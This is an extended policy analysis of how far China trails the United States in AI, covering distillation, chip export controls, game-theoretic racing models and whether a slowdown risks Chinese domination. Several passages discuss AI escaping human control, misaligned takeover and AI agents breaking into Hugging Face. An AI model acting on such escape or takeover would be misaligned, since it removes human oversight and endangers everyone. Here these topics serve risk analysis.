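Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated the lag of China's open-weight models using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the estimate as 4.4 months. Mozilla also found that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its data end on 1 September, before the United States tightened its chip controls.

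Some claims that the gap has closed are based on models' scores rather than on how many months China is behind. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. A small difference in score can still take months to make up.

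These measures all compare released models. American companies often keep their strongest models unreleased for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so the real lead is probably longer than the public one. Seven months is a reasonable central estimate, with a low estimate of four and a high estimate of nine.

### What China gains by following

The newsletter ChinaTalk published the fullest estimate of China's dependence on American work in late 2026. It concludes that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States. It calls this following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Chinese developers can do it in several ways:

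- **Distillation.** A developer prompts one model and trains another on the answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that companies often do this legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies copying American models without permission. Anthropic says five of them collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.
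- **Known methods.** Researchers read American blog posts and hear ideas at parties in San Francisco. They can also adopt techniques that an American company has already shown to work.
- **Cheaper training material.** American companies pay a premium for new datasets and for simulated tasks on which models practise. Suppliers often sell the same material for much less a few months later.
- **Espionage.** Spies can steal research secrets or a trained model itself.
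- **American chips.** Chinese companies smuggle them or rent them abroad. ChinaTalk mostly leaves these out of its estimate.

The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, calculates from the past relation between computing power and capability that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation reduces the lead by 6.5 months, relying partly on DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model. ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of following is a little larger, because distillation is only one of the ways a follower gains.

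If capability rises with the logarithm of computing power, an advantage of *R* times gives a lead of 13 × log *R* / log 16 months, or about 3¼ months for each doubling of *R*. A fourfold advantage gives 6.5 months, which explains why 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likens distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The 6.5 months is less certain than it looks. ChinaTalk estimates that the true American lead is about nine months, two months longer than the public one. If computing power alone would give America a 13-month lead, following would be reducing it by only four months. Part of the difference could also come from Chinese companies getting more out of each chip. ChinaTalk doubts this, since companies with more chips can run more experiments, and Chinese discoveries also spread to American companies.

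Other specialists disagree about how much copying helps. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, like ChinaTalk, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that data from American models gives training a useful start but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the copying campaigns Anthropic disclosed probably had very mixed effects. Copying can't entirely replace computing power. Epoch AI notes that even a company that instantly understood a rival's new method would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival moved further ahead.

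American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects people to find ways round them. A company can hide its model's reasoning, but a customer who uses the model to write software still sees the files it edits and the tests it runs. Chinese companies can train on those actions and check the resulting code themselves.

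### Limits on inputs and delays in release

ChinaTalk applies its estimate to two policies. The first limits what companies put into development, such as by capping computing power or restricting the use of AI to automate research. The United States would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. By the formula above, companies would lose about 3.25 months if they gave up half their computing power and 6.5 months if they gave up three-quarters. To lose twelve months, as in the running example, they would have to give up about 92 percent, which is much harsher than most plausible caps.

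However, the formula describes past progress. If AI is about to greatly speed up AI research, limiting automated research could slow progress far more than losing some chips would.

Under the second policy, companies keep developing but wait longer to release each new model. Suppose Chinese companies gain six months by learning from released American models, and American companies add six months of testing. Chinese companies would then get new models to learn from roughly six months later, so the balance might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold and perhaps widen. American companies would lose revenue, but their customers wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese competitors.

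Delaying a release doesn't protect against spies, though. It also doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, so it does little about dangerous models inside a company, which is where the July attack on Hugging Face began. It may therefore be a safety measure that does little to help China catch up, but we can't infer from this how much pacing would help China.

### The running example under three assumptions

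Suppose the United States leads China by seven months, following saves China 6.5 months, and American developers make no progress for a year. The last column below shows how much later someone first reaches a dangerous level of capability, compared with no slowdown.

| China's benefit from following | Chinese progress during the year | Position afterwards | Extra time before anyone reaches a dangerous level |
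|---|---|---|---|
| China keeps its speed | 12 months' worth | China 5 months ahead | 7 months |
| It loses half the benefit | 8¾ months' worth | China nearly 2 months ahead | About 10 months |
| It loses all of it | 5½ months' worth | United States 1½ months ahead | 12 months |

The first row is a naive subtraction. It assumes that China catches up after seven months and then maintains the same pace for five more with nobody ahead to copy. That is possible if Beren is right that copying matters little, but otherwise unlikely.

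The last row is also doubtful. It requires Chinese developers to fall below half their normal speed, even though they would keep everything they had already learned and could go on copying American models for the first months, while those models were still ahead of theirs. The middle row is the most plausible of the three, though nobody has tested any of them.

The second and fourth columns show that the more China depends on the United States, the less a slowdown lets it catch up and the more time the slowdown gains for safety. An assessor who assumes heavy dependence when estimating how far China catches up should also assume it when estimating the time gained. The benefit of new defences against distillation should be counted only once, because if they succeed before the slowdown begins, they lengthen the American lead and leave less Chinese progress for the slowdown to prevent.

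### What chip controls add

By the end of 2027, American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of this supply is legal. In 2026, Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just under the export limits. They also rent better chips in other countries, mostly Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, planning to train a model there and take it home.

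*America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* (Mint, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented computing power makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. If the United States cut off both sources completely, its advantage would rise from 16 times to about 29, adding 2.8 months to its lead according to the formula. In the middle row of the table, the United States would then finish about a month ahead.

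US curbs on overseas computing are already affecting Chinese companies. The new flagship model from Zhipu, which makes the GLM series, was due in November but may not appear until 2027, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Someone familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could double to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* expects the gap to reach as much as nine months.

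Critics dispute how well the controls work and what they will do in the long run. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* finds that restrictions on chipmaking machines have slowed China's chip industry considerably, but that restrictions on chips haven't stopped Chinese companies from producing competitive models. Supporters blame weak enforcement for this. After Malaysia began requiring export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

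Nvidia's argument for selling China more chips suits its own business, but others share its concern. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* thinks the controls could speed up China's switch to its own chips. Beijing seems to want that switch anyway, since it told companies to hold off buying an Nvidia chip that Washington had approved for sale. Selling more chips might therefore do less to keep Chinese companies using Nvidia's products than Nvidia hopes.

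How well export controls protect a slowdown depends on its timing. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and analysts expect Huawei's chips to fill part of the gap by 2027. Controls probably protect a slowdown best after the stockpiles age and before Chinese factories catch up, but nobody knows how long that period will last.

### Whether any lead would feel large enough

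Qian doubts that a longer lead would make Americans willing to slow down. Several people in Washington told her that stricter controls would make them more comfortable with pacing, but none could say how large a lead would be enough. Sacks has said that every month counts because the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China," but he could make the same argument with a two-year lead.

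She thinks a general fear of China drives the demand for a bigger lead, and that two supposed Chinese advantages sustain it, abundant electricity and the return of Chinese researchers from abroad. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses most of it, and extra power helps little without advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. In her view, neither advantage would change much during a slowdown.

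The United States probably has more strong unreleased models than China, because holding models back is mainly an American habit, though China may have made progress in secret that public tests can't detect. A Chinese government project that pooled the country's chips would be more worrying than hidden progress. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that China could catch up or even lead this way, because what counts is the computing power in a single project. If pooling cut the American advantage in computing power from 16 times to five times, the formula would give a lead of about 7.5 months, not counting anything China gained by following. An assessor should therefore watch where China's chips are going as well as its test scores.

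Others worry that China will put AI to use faster. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting a lag in models and trying to win through applications. This concern is fair, but it is about how much advantage a lead in models gives, and a bigger lead wouldn't remove it. American businesses and the government could also keep adopting existing models during the slowdown.

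These replies justify a safety margin, which can be stated in months. Anyone who rejects a slowdown because the lead is too short should be able to say what lead would be long enough. If they can't, the size of the lead is probably not their real objection.

### The chance of losing the lead

A rough estimate can assume a 25 percent chance each for the four-month and nine-month leads and 50 percent for the seven-month lead. It can also assume a 30 percent chance that China keeps its speed, 50 percent that it loses half the benefit of following, and 20 percent that it loses all of it. With these probabilities, China comes out ahead after the twelve-month slowdown about 73 percent of the time. If chip controls add the full 2.8 months to every lead, the figure falls to about 43 percent. Without the extra controls, it rises to about 83 percent if copying matters less, with a 50 percent chance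 that China keeps its speed, 40 percent that it loses half the benefit, and 10 percent that it loses all of it.

A defensible estimate is that the twelve-month slowdown has a 40 to 80 percent chance of ending the United States' lead. The weights behind this range are judgements, and a state project that pooled China's chips would raise the chance. In many of the cases where the United States loses its lead, it would fall only slightly behind, like the deficit of nearly two months in the middle row, so the chance of Chinese domination is lower.

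Shorter slowdowns are much less likely to let China catch up. A six-month slowdown would do so only if the United States leads by about four months, so the chance is at most 25 percent under the same weights. Even with that lead, a three-month slowdown would leave the United States about a month ahead.

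## Checking what a lead in AI would secure

A China that came out of the slowdown two months ahead would have slightly better AI models than the United States, which is a long way from ruling the world. To get from such a lead to lasting domination, four things have to happen:

1. AI speeds up AI research so much that a lead of months becomes a wide gap in capability.
2. The leader turns that gap into military forces that no rival can match.
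3. Those forces neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons.
4. The leader coerces everyone else and keeps its advantage.

The leader must also stay in control of its AI throughout. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) includes the fourth step in its definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which requires the ability to stay dominant indefinitely. Other definitions require only enough superiority to achieve domination, so an advantage can be "decisive" under them even if it would not last.

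### Why Aschenbrenner thinks months could be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a lead in superintelligence could be militarily decisive in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

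He expects this advantage to defeat nuclear weapons too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage warheads, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

He is more cautious about a lead of only a few months. He calls it "plausible" that months could be decisive *if* there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that it goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within a few months. The first superintelligences might then win before anyone had built new weapons, for instance by shutting down an enemy's armed forces through hacking.

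The argument depends heavily on that condition. A century of progress in a decade is ten years of progress per year. At that rate, a two-year lead equals 20 years of military technology, the gap in the Gulf War, but a two-month lead equals less than two years. For two months to equal 20 years, progress would have to run at 120 times its normal speed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the underlying idea as a "phase change", a point at which AI becomes capable enough for the leader to make its advantage permanent. Without such a point, a short lead would not secure a lasting advantage.

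### How his premises have fared

Events have supported some of Aschenbrenner's premises. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible, because AI coding agents are now crucial to AI engineering. When China's best models matched only those of second-tier American companies, Aschenbrenner also predicted that China could compete, and it is now months behind.

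He was less accurate about how China would do it. He expected China to build more than the United States and steal American algorithms, and he thought electricity, not chips, would limit the largest projects. Chinese companies still have far less computing power than their American rivals and depend on American chips. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective on a personal blog, finds his forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than his political ones. It notes that the United States has loosened export controls where he expected tighter security. According to Rendall and colleagues, China is also not obviously behaving as if it were racing to superintelligence.

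The military steps are still untested. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into a company, but disabling an army is much harder.

Aschenbrenner, whom people often cite against slowing down, wants the United States to have a long lead partly so that it can "cash in" some of it for safety. He suggests that developers might need to delay by six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A two-year lead would leave room for this, while a two-month lead would leave no margin. By his reasoning, a twelve-month slowdown is too long for a country that leads by seven months, but a shorter one may be a good use of its lead.

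### Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in no country's interest, even the likely winner's. They grant advocates of racing that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it would give a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gains that control, and that a rival is racing or probably will.

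1. A country that races gives up some safety for speed.
2. AI development carries several largely independent risks of catastrophe, meaning at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. The risks are takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems.
3. Racing raises these risks for the winner too, and solving alignment would remove only the risk of a misaligned takeover.
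4. Being first may not bring a decisive advantage anyway.
5. A country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, and can also use agreements or deterrence.
6. So racing is a bad choice even for a purely selfish country.

The number of risks makes premise 3 persuasive. If racing raised each of the five risks from 3 percent to 4 percent (invented figures), the chance of at least one catastrophe would rise from about 14 percent to 18 percent. Many of the remedies are laws and treaties, which better AI can't speed up much. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because a test that reveals a dangerous model achieves little if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

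The argument is weaker where it compares the options directly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff table initially gives a country 4 for racing alone and 3 if both countries hold back. Because of premise 4, they lower the 4 to 3, so racing is no longer always the best choice. But the numbers only express an order of preference, and lowering the 4 to 3.5 would not have changed that order. They later raise the score for mutual restraint to 5 because of the benefits of cooperation, but this strengthens the case for restraint only if the rival cooperates.

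In every version of the table, a country whose rival races does better by racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They add that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which would make the case against racing stronger than their scores suggest. So their argument is strong against an all-out race but gives only limited support to a slowdown by American developers alone.

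### Why being first may not be enough

Premise 4 matters most for the chain because it applies to a Chinese lead as much as to an American one. Progress may be too gradual to produce what advocates of racing tend to imagine, a level of AI that defeats every level below it. A country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a view, based on the history of technologies such as electricity, that military strength would still depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones. If so, slow progress in robotics would delay the military benefits of better AI.

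The trailing country can also steal the leader's models. AI companies are generally thought to reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 keeps out the best-resourced state spies. Americans usually worry about theft by Chinese spies, but American spies could also steal China's models if China took the lead, and American companies would have plenty of chips to run them on.

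Even without theft, those chips would let American companies run many more automated researchers than Chinese companies could. A two-month Chinese lead would grow into a wide gap only if an intelligence explosion began while China was ahead and ran too fast for the Americans to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that this could happen if each generation of AI found much better algorithms for building the next.

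### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Even if China were far ahead in AI, it would still face American nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and others, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI probably won't change this. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which is why North Korea, with a tiny economy and 7 percent of the American population, is quite secure against invasion. An economic boom or swarms of excellent drones would not make it safe for a rival to invade a nuclear power.

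To escape retaliation, the leader would need a first strike that destroyed its enemy's nuclear forces, or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at nearly the same time, and would involve thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. An attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 hidden weapons would have only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all.

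Even a strike that would probably succeed might not be worth the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large the prize must be. If the strike succeeds with probability π and failure would do the attacker harm *D*, the prize must exceed (1 − π)*D*/π, ignoring other losses. With a 90 percent chance of success, the attacker should strike only if domination is worth more than a ninth of the harm retaliation would do. The paper claims AGI is different because whoever first gets AGI that obeys them dominates completely, with no threat of retaliation. But its model assumes this, and Fearon's chapter is an argument against it.

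Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be no easier to achieve. The weaker side could use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. Even if missile defence became perfect, that side could smuggle bombs into the enemy's country or hide them on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. A state could guard against hacking by cutting its command systems off from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes.

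Fearon concedes that AI could help a country seize territory from states without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power cares less about. He also grants that better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and that a one-sided ability to shut down an enemy's command systems could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least in the short run. The countermeasures he describes take time to put in place, which is a problem if a wide gap opens within months. But the attacker also needs time to build new weapons and train forces to use them. A large Chinese lead therefore seems more likely to bring regional dominance than control of the world.

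Rendall and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee a superintelligence's methods. People speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

This is a good reason not to put the chance near zero, but it doesn't support any particular higher figure. Some of Fearon's limits also hold no matter what methods a superintelligence discovers. If a general chooses an attack route by tossing a coin in private, nobody can know the result beforehand, though an opponent who could block every route wouldn't need to know it. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. He also argues that if AGI might have any power that physics allows, racing to get it makes little sense, because nobody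 could safely trust even their own government with it.

### A lead in systems that nobody controls

A country gains nothing from being first if it can't control what it has built. Rendall and colleagues warn that if a superintelligence escaped human control, it might itself end up at the top of the international order.

This objection is most serious for short leads. A two-month lead would be decisive only if the intelligence explosion were extremely fast, but the leader would then have little time to check each new system before it helped build the next, and would be more likely to lose control. Fearon doesn't discuss this danger in any detail and says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten global security on their own.

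Cases in which China loses control of its AI still count, but as extinction or disempowerment rather than Chinese domination. The objection is much weaker if alignment is easy, because China could then probably control a superintelligence and the extra year of safety work would achieve less. An assessor shouldn't assume that alignment is easy when estimating the risk of Chinese domination but hard when estimating the benefit of a slowdown.

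### The chance that a lost lead becomes lasting domination

The estimates below assume that China finishes the twelve-month slowdown slightly ahead. Each probability also assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The estimates are judgements, since neither side of this dispute offers figures for these steps.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's lead grows into a wide gap before the United States catches up | 10% | 20% | 40% |
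| China keeps control of its AI | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| China gains military supremacy, including over nuclear forces | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| China uses it to dominate other countries and keeps it | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| All four | 0.15% | 1.75% | 13% |

The first step gets a low estimate because American companies would have far more computing power, and the third gets one because of the countermeasures Fearon describes. The last step is uncertain because a state may want security and influence without wanting to run the world.

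Multiplying the four low figures together, or the four high ones, gives extremes that few people should believe. The middle figure is probably a little too low, because China might get around nuclear deterrence by means the table leaves out, such as mass persuasion or economic dependence. If China takes a narrow lead, a defensible estimate of the chance that it leads to lasting domination is 1 to 10 percent, with 3 percent as the central figure. A longer Chinese lead would justify a higher estimate.

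The 3 percent probability covers only lasting domination. A lost lead is much more likely to bring greater Chinese influence or trouble over Taiwan, and an assessor should count those harms separately. The 3 percent also shouldn't be combined with the average badness of 25 from the earlier example of a Chinese-led future. That average already allowed for a large chance that China would gain only influence, so combining the two would discount the danger twice.

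## Predicting how a rival responds to restraint

The estimates so far assume that an American slowdown affects China only by giving its developers less to copy. But the Chinese government also decides how much effort to put into AI. It could use the slowdown to overtake the United States, carry on as before, or slow down too.

China's choice should depend on how much it fears an American victory, how much it fears losing control of its own AI, and what it can observe. If American companies released fewer models, Chinese officials could not easily tell whether research had slowed or the companies were keeping their best work secret. They would have no reason to relax if they couldn't see a slowdown or didn't believe in it.

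### Giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than risk-taking.

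Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. The team would have won one race in *n* without the cut, and in those races the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, each team chooses complete safety. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster.

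Teams behave differently when they know more. With *µ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and extra teams usually increase it. The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner among many teams is then probably capable enough not to need to take risks. It is safest for teams to know no one's capability, including their own, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. But if enmity is low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own, as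 in the second row.

This model leaves out the main benefit of the inspections that an agreement between governments would need. Inspectors would also report how a rival is behaving, which would let one country slow down on condition that the other does, but the teams in the model can't make such conditional choices. The finding about information, which seems to count against inspections, concerns knowledge of how capable rivals are, and published test scores already give both countries a rough idea of that.

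### Four regimes for two countries

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply a similar method to two states that must each either pause or race to superintelligence. The paper is a preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. It uses four quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state is ahead.
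- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is how bad a disaster is compared with the benefit of a safe win.
- Uncertainty, *σ*, is described as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, though in the formulas it only makes the winner harder to predict.

A safe win pays 1, a safe loss pays 1 − *W*, and a disaster pays −*C* to both states. If the winner paused, its AI is certain to be safe. If it raced, there is a 15 percent chance of disaster. A state's expected payoff is therefore

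P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*],

where *s* is its own safety level and *r* is its rival's, each 1 for pausing and 0.85 for racing. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/*σ*)). Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by exp(0.15/*σ*), or about 4.5 if *σ* is 0.1.

These payoffs produce four regimes. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each state prefers to do what it expects the other to do, whether that is pausing or racing. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

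Suppose the United States and China are equally capable, *W* = 1, and *σ* = 0.1. Each cell below shows the American payoff, first with *C* = 1 and then with *C* = 3. China's payoffs are the mirror image.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 0.50, then 0.50 | 0.06, then −0.19 |
| United States races | 0.57, then 0.33 | 0.28, then −0.03 |

With *C* = 1, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. Both countries race and get 0.28, although they would have got 0.50 if both had paused. This is Preemption, which here is a prisoner's dilemma. With *C* = 3, the United States does better by pausing if China pauses and by racing if China races, which is Trust. The game changes from Preemption to Trust at a *C* of about 1.6. Above about 8.9, pausing is best whatever the other side does, which is Safe Harmony.

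If *C* stays at 3 and the United States has a lead of 0.2, it wins 88 percent of the time when both countries make the same choice. The United States does better by pausing whatever China does. China does better by racing, because that raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. This is Subversion, and it is a problem for those who want a longer American lead before any slowdown, because with a longer lead the United States gives up less by pausing but China has a stronger reason to take risks.

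Mutual restraint is easier to sustain if winning matters less or the outcome is harder to predict. Between equals, either lowering *W* to 0.7 or doubling *σ* to 0.2 cuts the value of *C* at which Preemption ends from 1.6 to about 0.8. Fear of disaster and friendlier relations are substitutes, because only the relative sizes of the payoffs matter. The enmity *e* of the 2013 model equals *W*/(1 + *C*) here, so raising *C* from 1 to 3 with *W* at 1 has the same effect as halving enmity from 0.5 to 0.25.

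The weakest assumption is that pausing removes the whole 15 percent risk. Even if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, which is assumed to be always safe. An earlier estimate was that a year of extra safety work removes about a tenth of the risk if dangerous systems are two years away. If pausing removed only a tenth of the risk but still slowed a state by the same amount, Preemption between equals would end at a *C* of about 21, not 1.6.

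The invented badness scores from earlier (100 for extinction, 25 for a Chinese-led future and 10 for an American-led one) give the United States a *C* of 5. That means Trust if pausing removes all the risk, but Preemption if it removes only a tenth of it.

Roussel and colleagues believe governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would make restraint more likely. Their evidence is mostly Western, such as American opinion polls and the founding of the British and American AI safety institutes. It is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders see the risk, and their view matters just as much in this game.

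### The Manhattan Trap

Racing might be a mistake even for someone who believes in its rewards. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions that advocates of racing make. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and states are well-informed, rational actors that care most about survival. They argue that under these assumptions a race is self-defeating for three reasons:

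1. If superintelligence is decisive, a rival has good reason to attack before anyone finishes building it.
2. An AI that can defeat every army is also a mortal danger to its makers if they lose control of it. It would be decisive only if its capabilities rose very suddenly, because other states could keep up with a gradual rise. A sudden rise also leaves the least time to develop controls.
3. The few people in charge of such an AI could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might end American democracy.

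Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, like the Trust regime, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0.

With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. But the required confidence depends heavily on the payoffs. In the 2×2 example with *C* = 3, which is also a trust dilemma, a state needs to be about 48 percent confident. So even if the race is a trust dilemma, a country may be unwise to hold back first.

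In their own example, the United States expects a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it expects a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as extinction even if China keeps control. A government concerned only with its own survival would build. They reply that both governments would still prefer that neither did. That is true, but in this example the United States would hold back only if it put the chance of China building anyway below 10 percent. The example leaves out the risks of war and of dictatorship at home, and including them would strengthen the case for holding back.

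The third danger also gives citizens a better reason not to race than it gives their rulers, because the officials who decide whether to race may expect to control the result. China's leaders have no democracy to lose, though they might worry that whoever ran the AI project could replace them.

The argument works well against anyone who thinks superintelligence would be decisive but treats racing towards it as safe. It is less effective against someone who accepts all three dangers and thinks China will race anyway, because answering that person requires evidence about China.

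### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a country as racing only if the main aim of its AI policy is to reach AGI before others do. A country can spend heavily on AI and want its companies to lead the world without racing in this sense.

By that standard, public evidence suggests that China isn't racing now. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the level of secrecy and control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

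Chinese conduct mostly fits this reading. Chinese companies release many of their best models openly, and President Xi Jinping presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. Beijing has also held companies back from buying an approved Nvidia chip. A government that expected the first AGI to decide everything would probably want every chip it could get and keep its best models at home. According to Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian report that draws partly on Bloomberg, Beijing supports faster AI development to raise industrial productivity.

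The other reading is that China would race if it could. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited this in arguing that the United States can't safely stop alone. Chinese companies also have far fewer chips than their American rivals, so their modest efforts may reflect a lack of means rather than a lack of interest. As long as China can follow a few months behind cheaply, it has little reason to start an expensive race early.

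Wu's roadmap is weak evidence about the state's aims, because a chief executive may talk about superintelligence to attract customers and investors. The shortage of chips is a better argument, because spending alone doesn't show whether a country is unwilling or unable to race. But the shortage doesn't explain why China would turn down chips or give away models. Better signs of a race would be a state project that pooled the country's chips, an end to open releases of the strongest models, or secrecy around ordinary AI research. A hidden project could exist without any of these signs, though one large enough to matter would be hard to hide.

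The two readings are compatible if the first describes the present and the second the future. China could start racing once its leaders believed that AGI would be decisive and that they could build it first. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to begin one. When President Trump says "whoever wins AI wins," he tells Beijing that the American government thinks the prize is enormous. A long American slowdown might then convince Chinese leaders that they could win it.

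### Beijing's answer to the pacing proposal

Beijing's reaction to Amodei's essay of September 2026 gives some direct evidence of how it responds to a call for restraint. Asked about the essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

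Both were reacting to more than the proposed slowdown. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei's essay also asked Washington to refuse China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. The newspaper's main complaint was about the order of these steps. According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), it accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese AI to widen the American lead before negotiating a slowdown.

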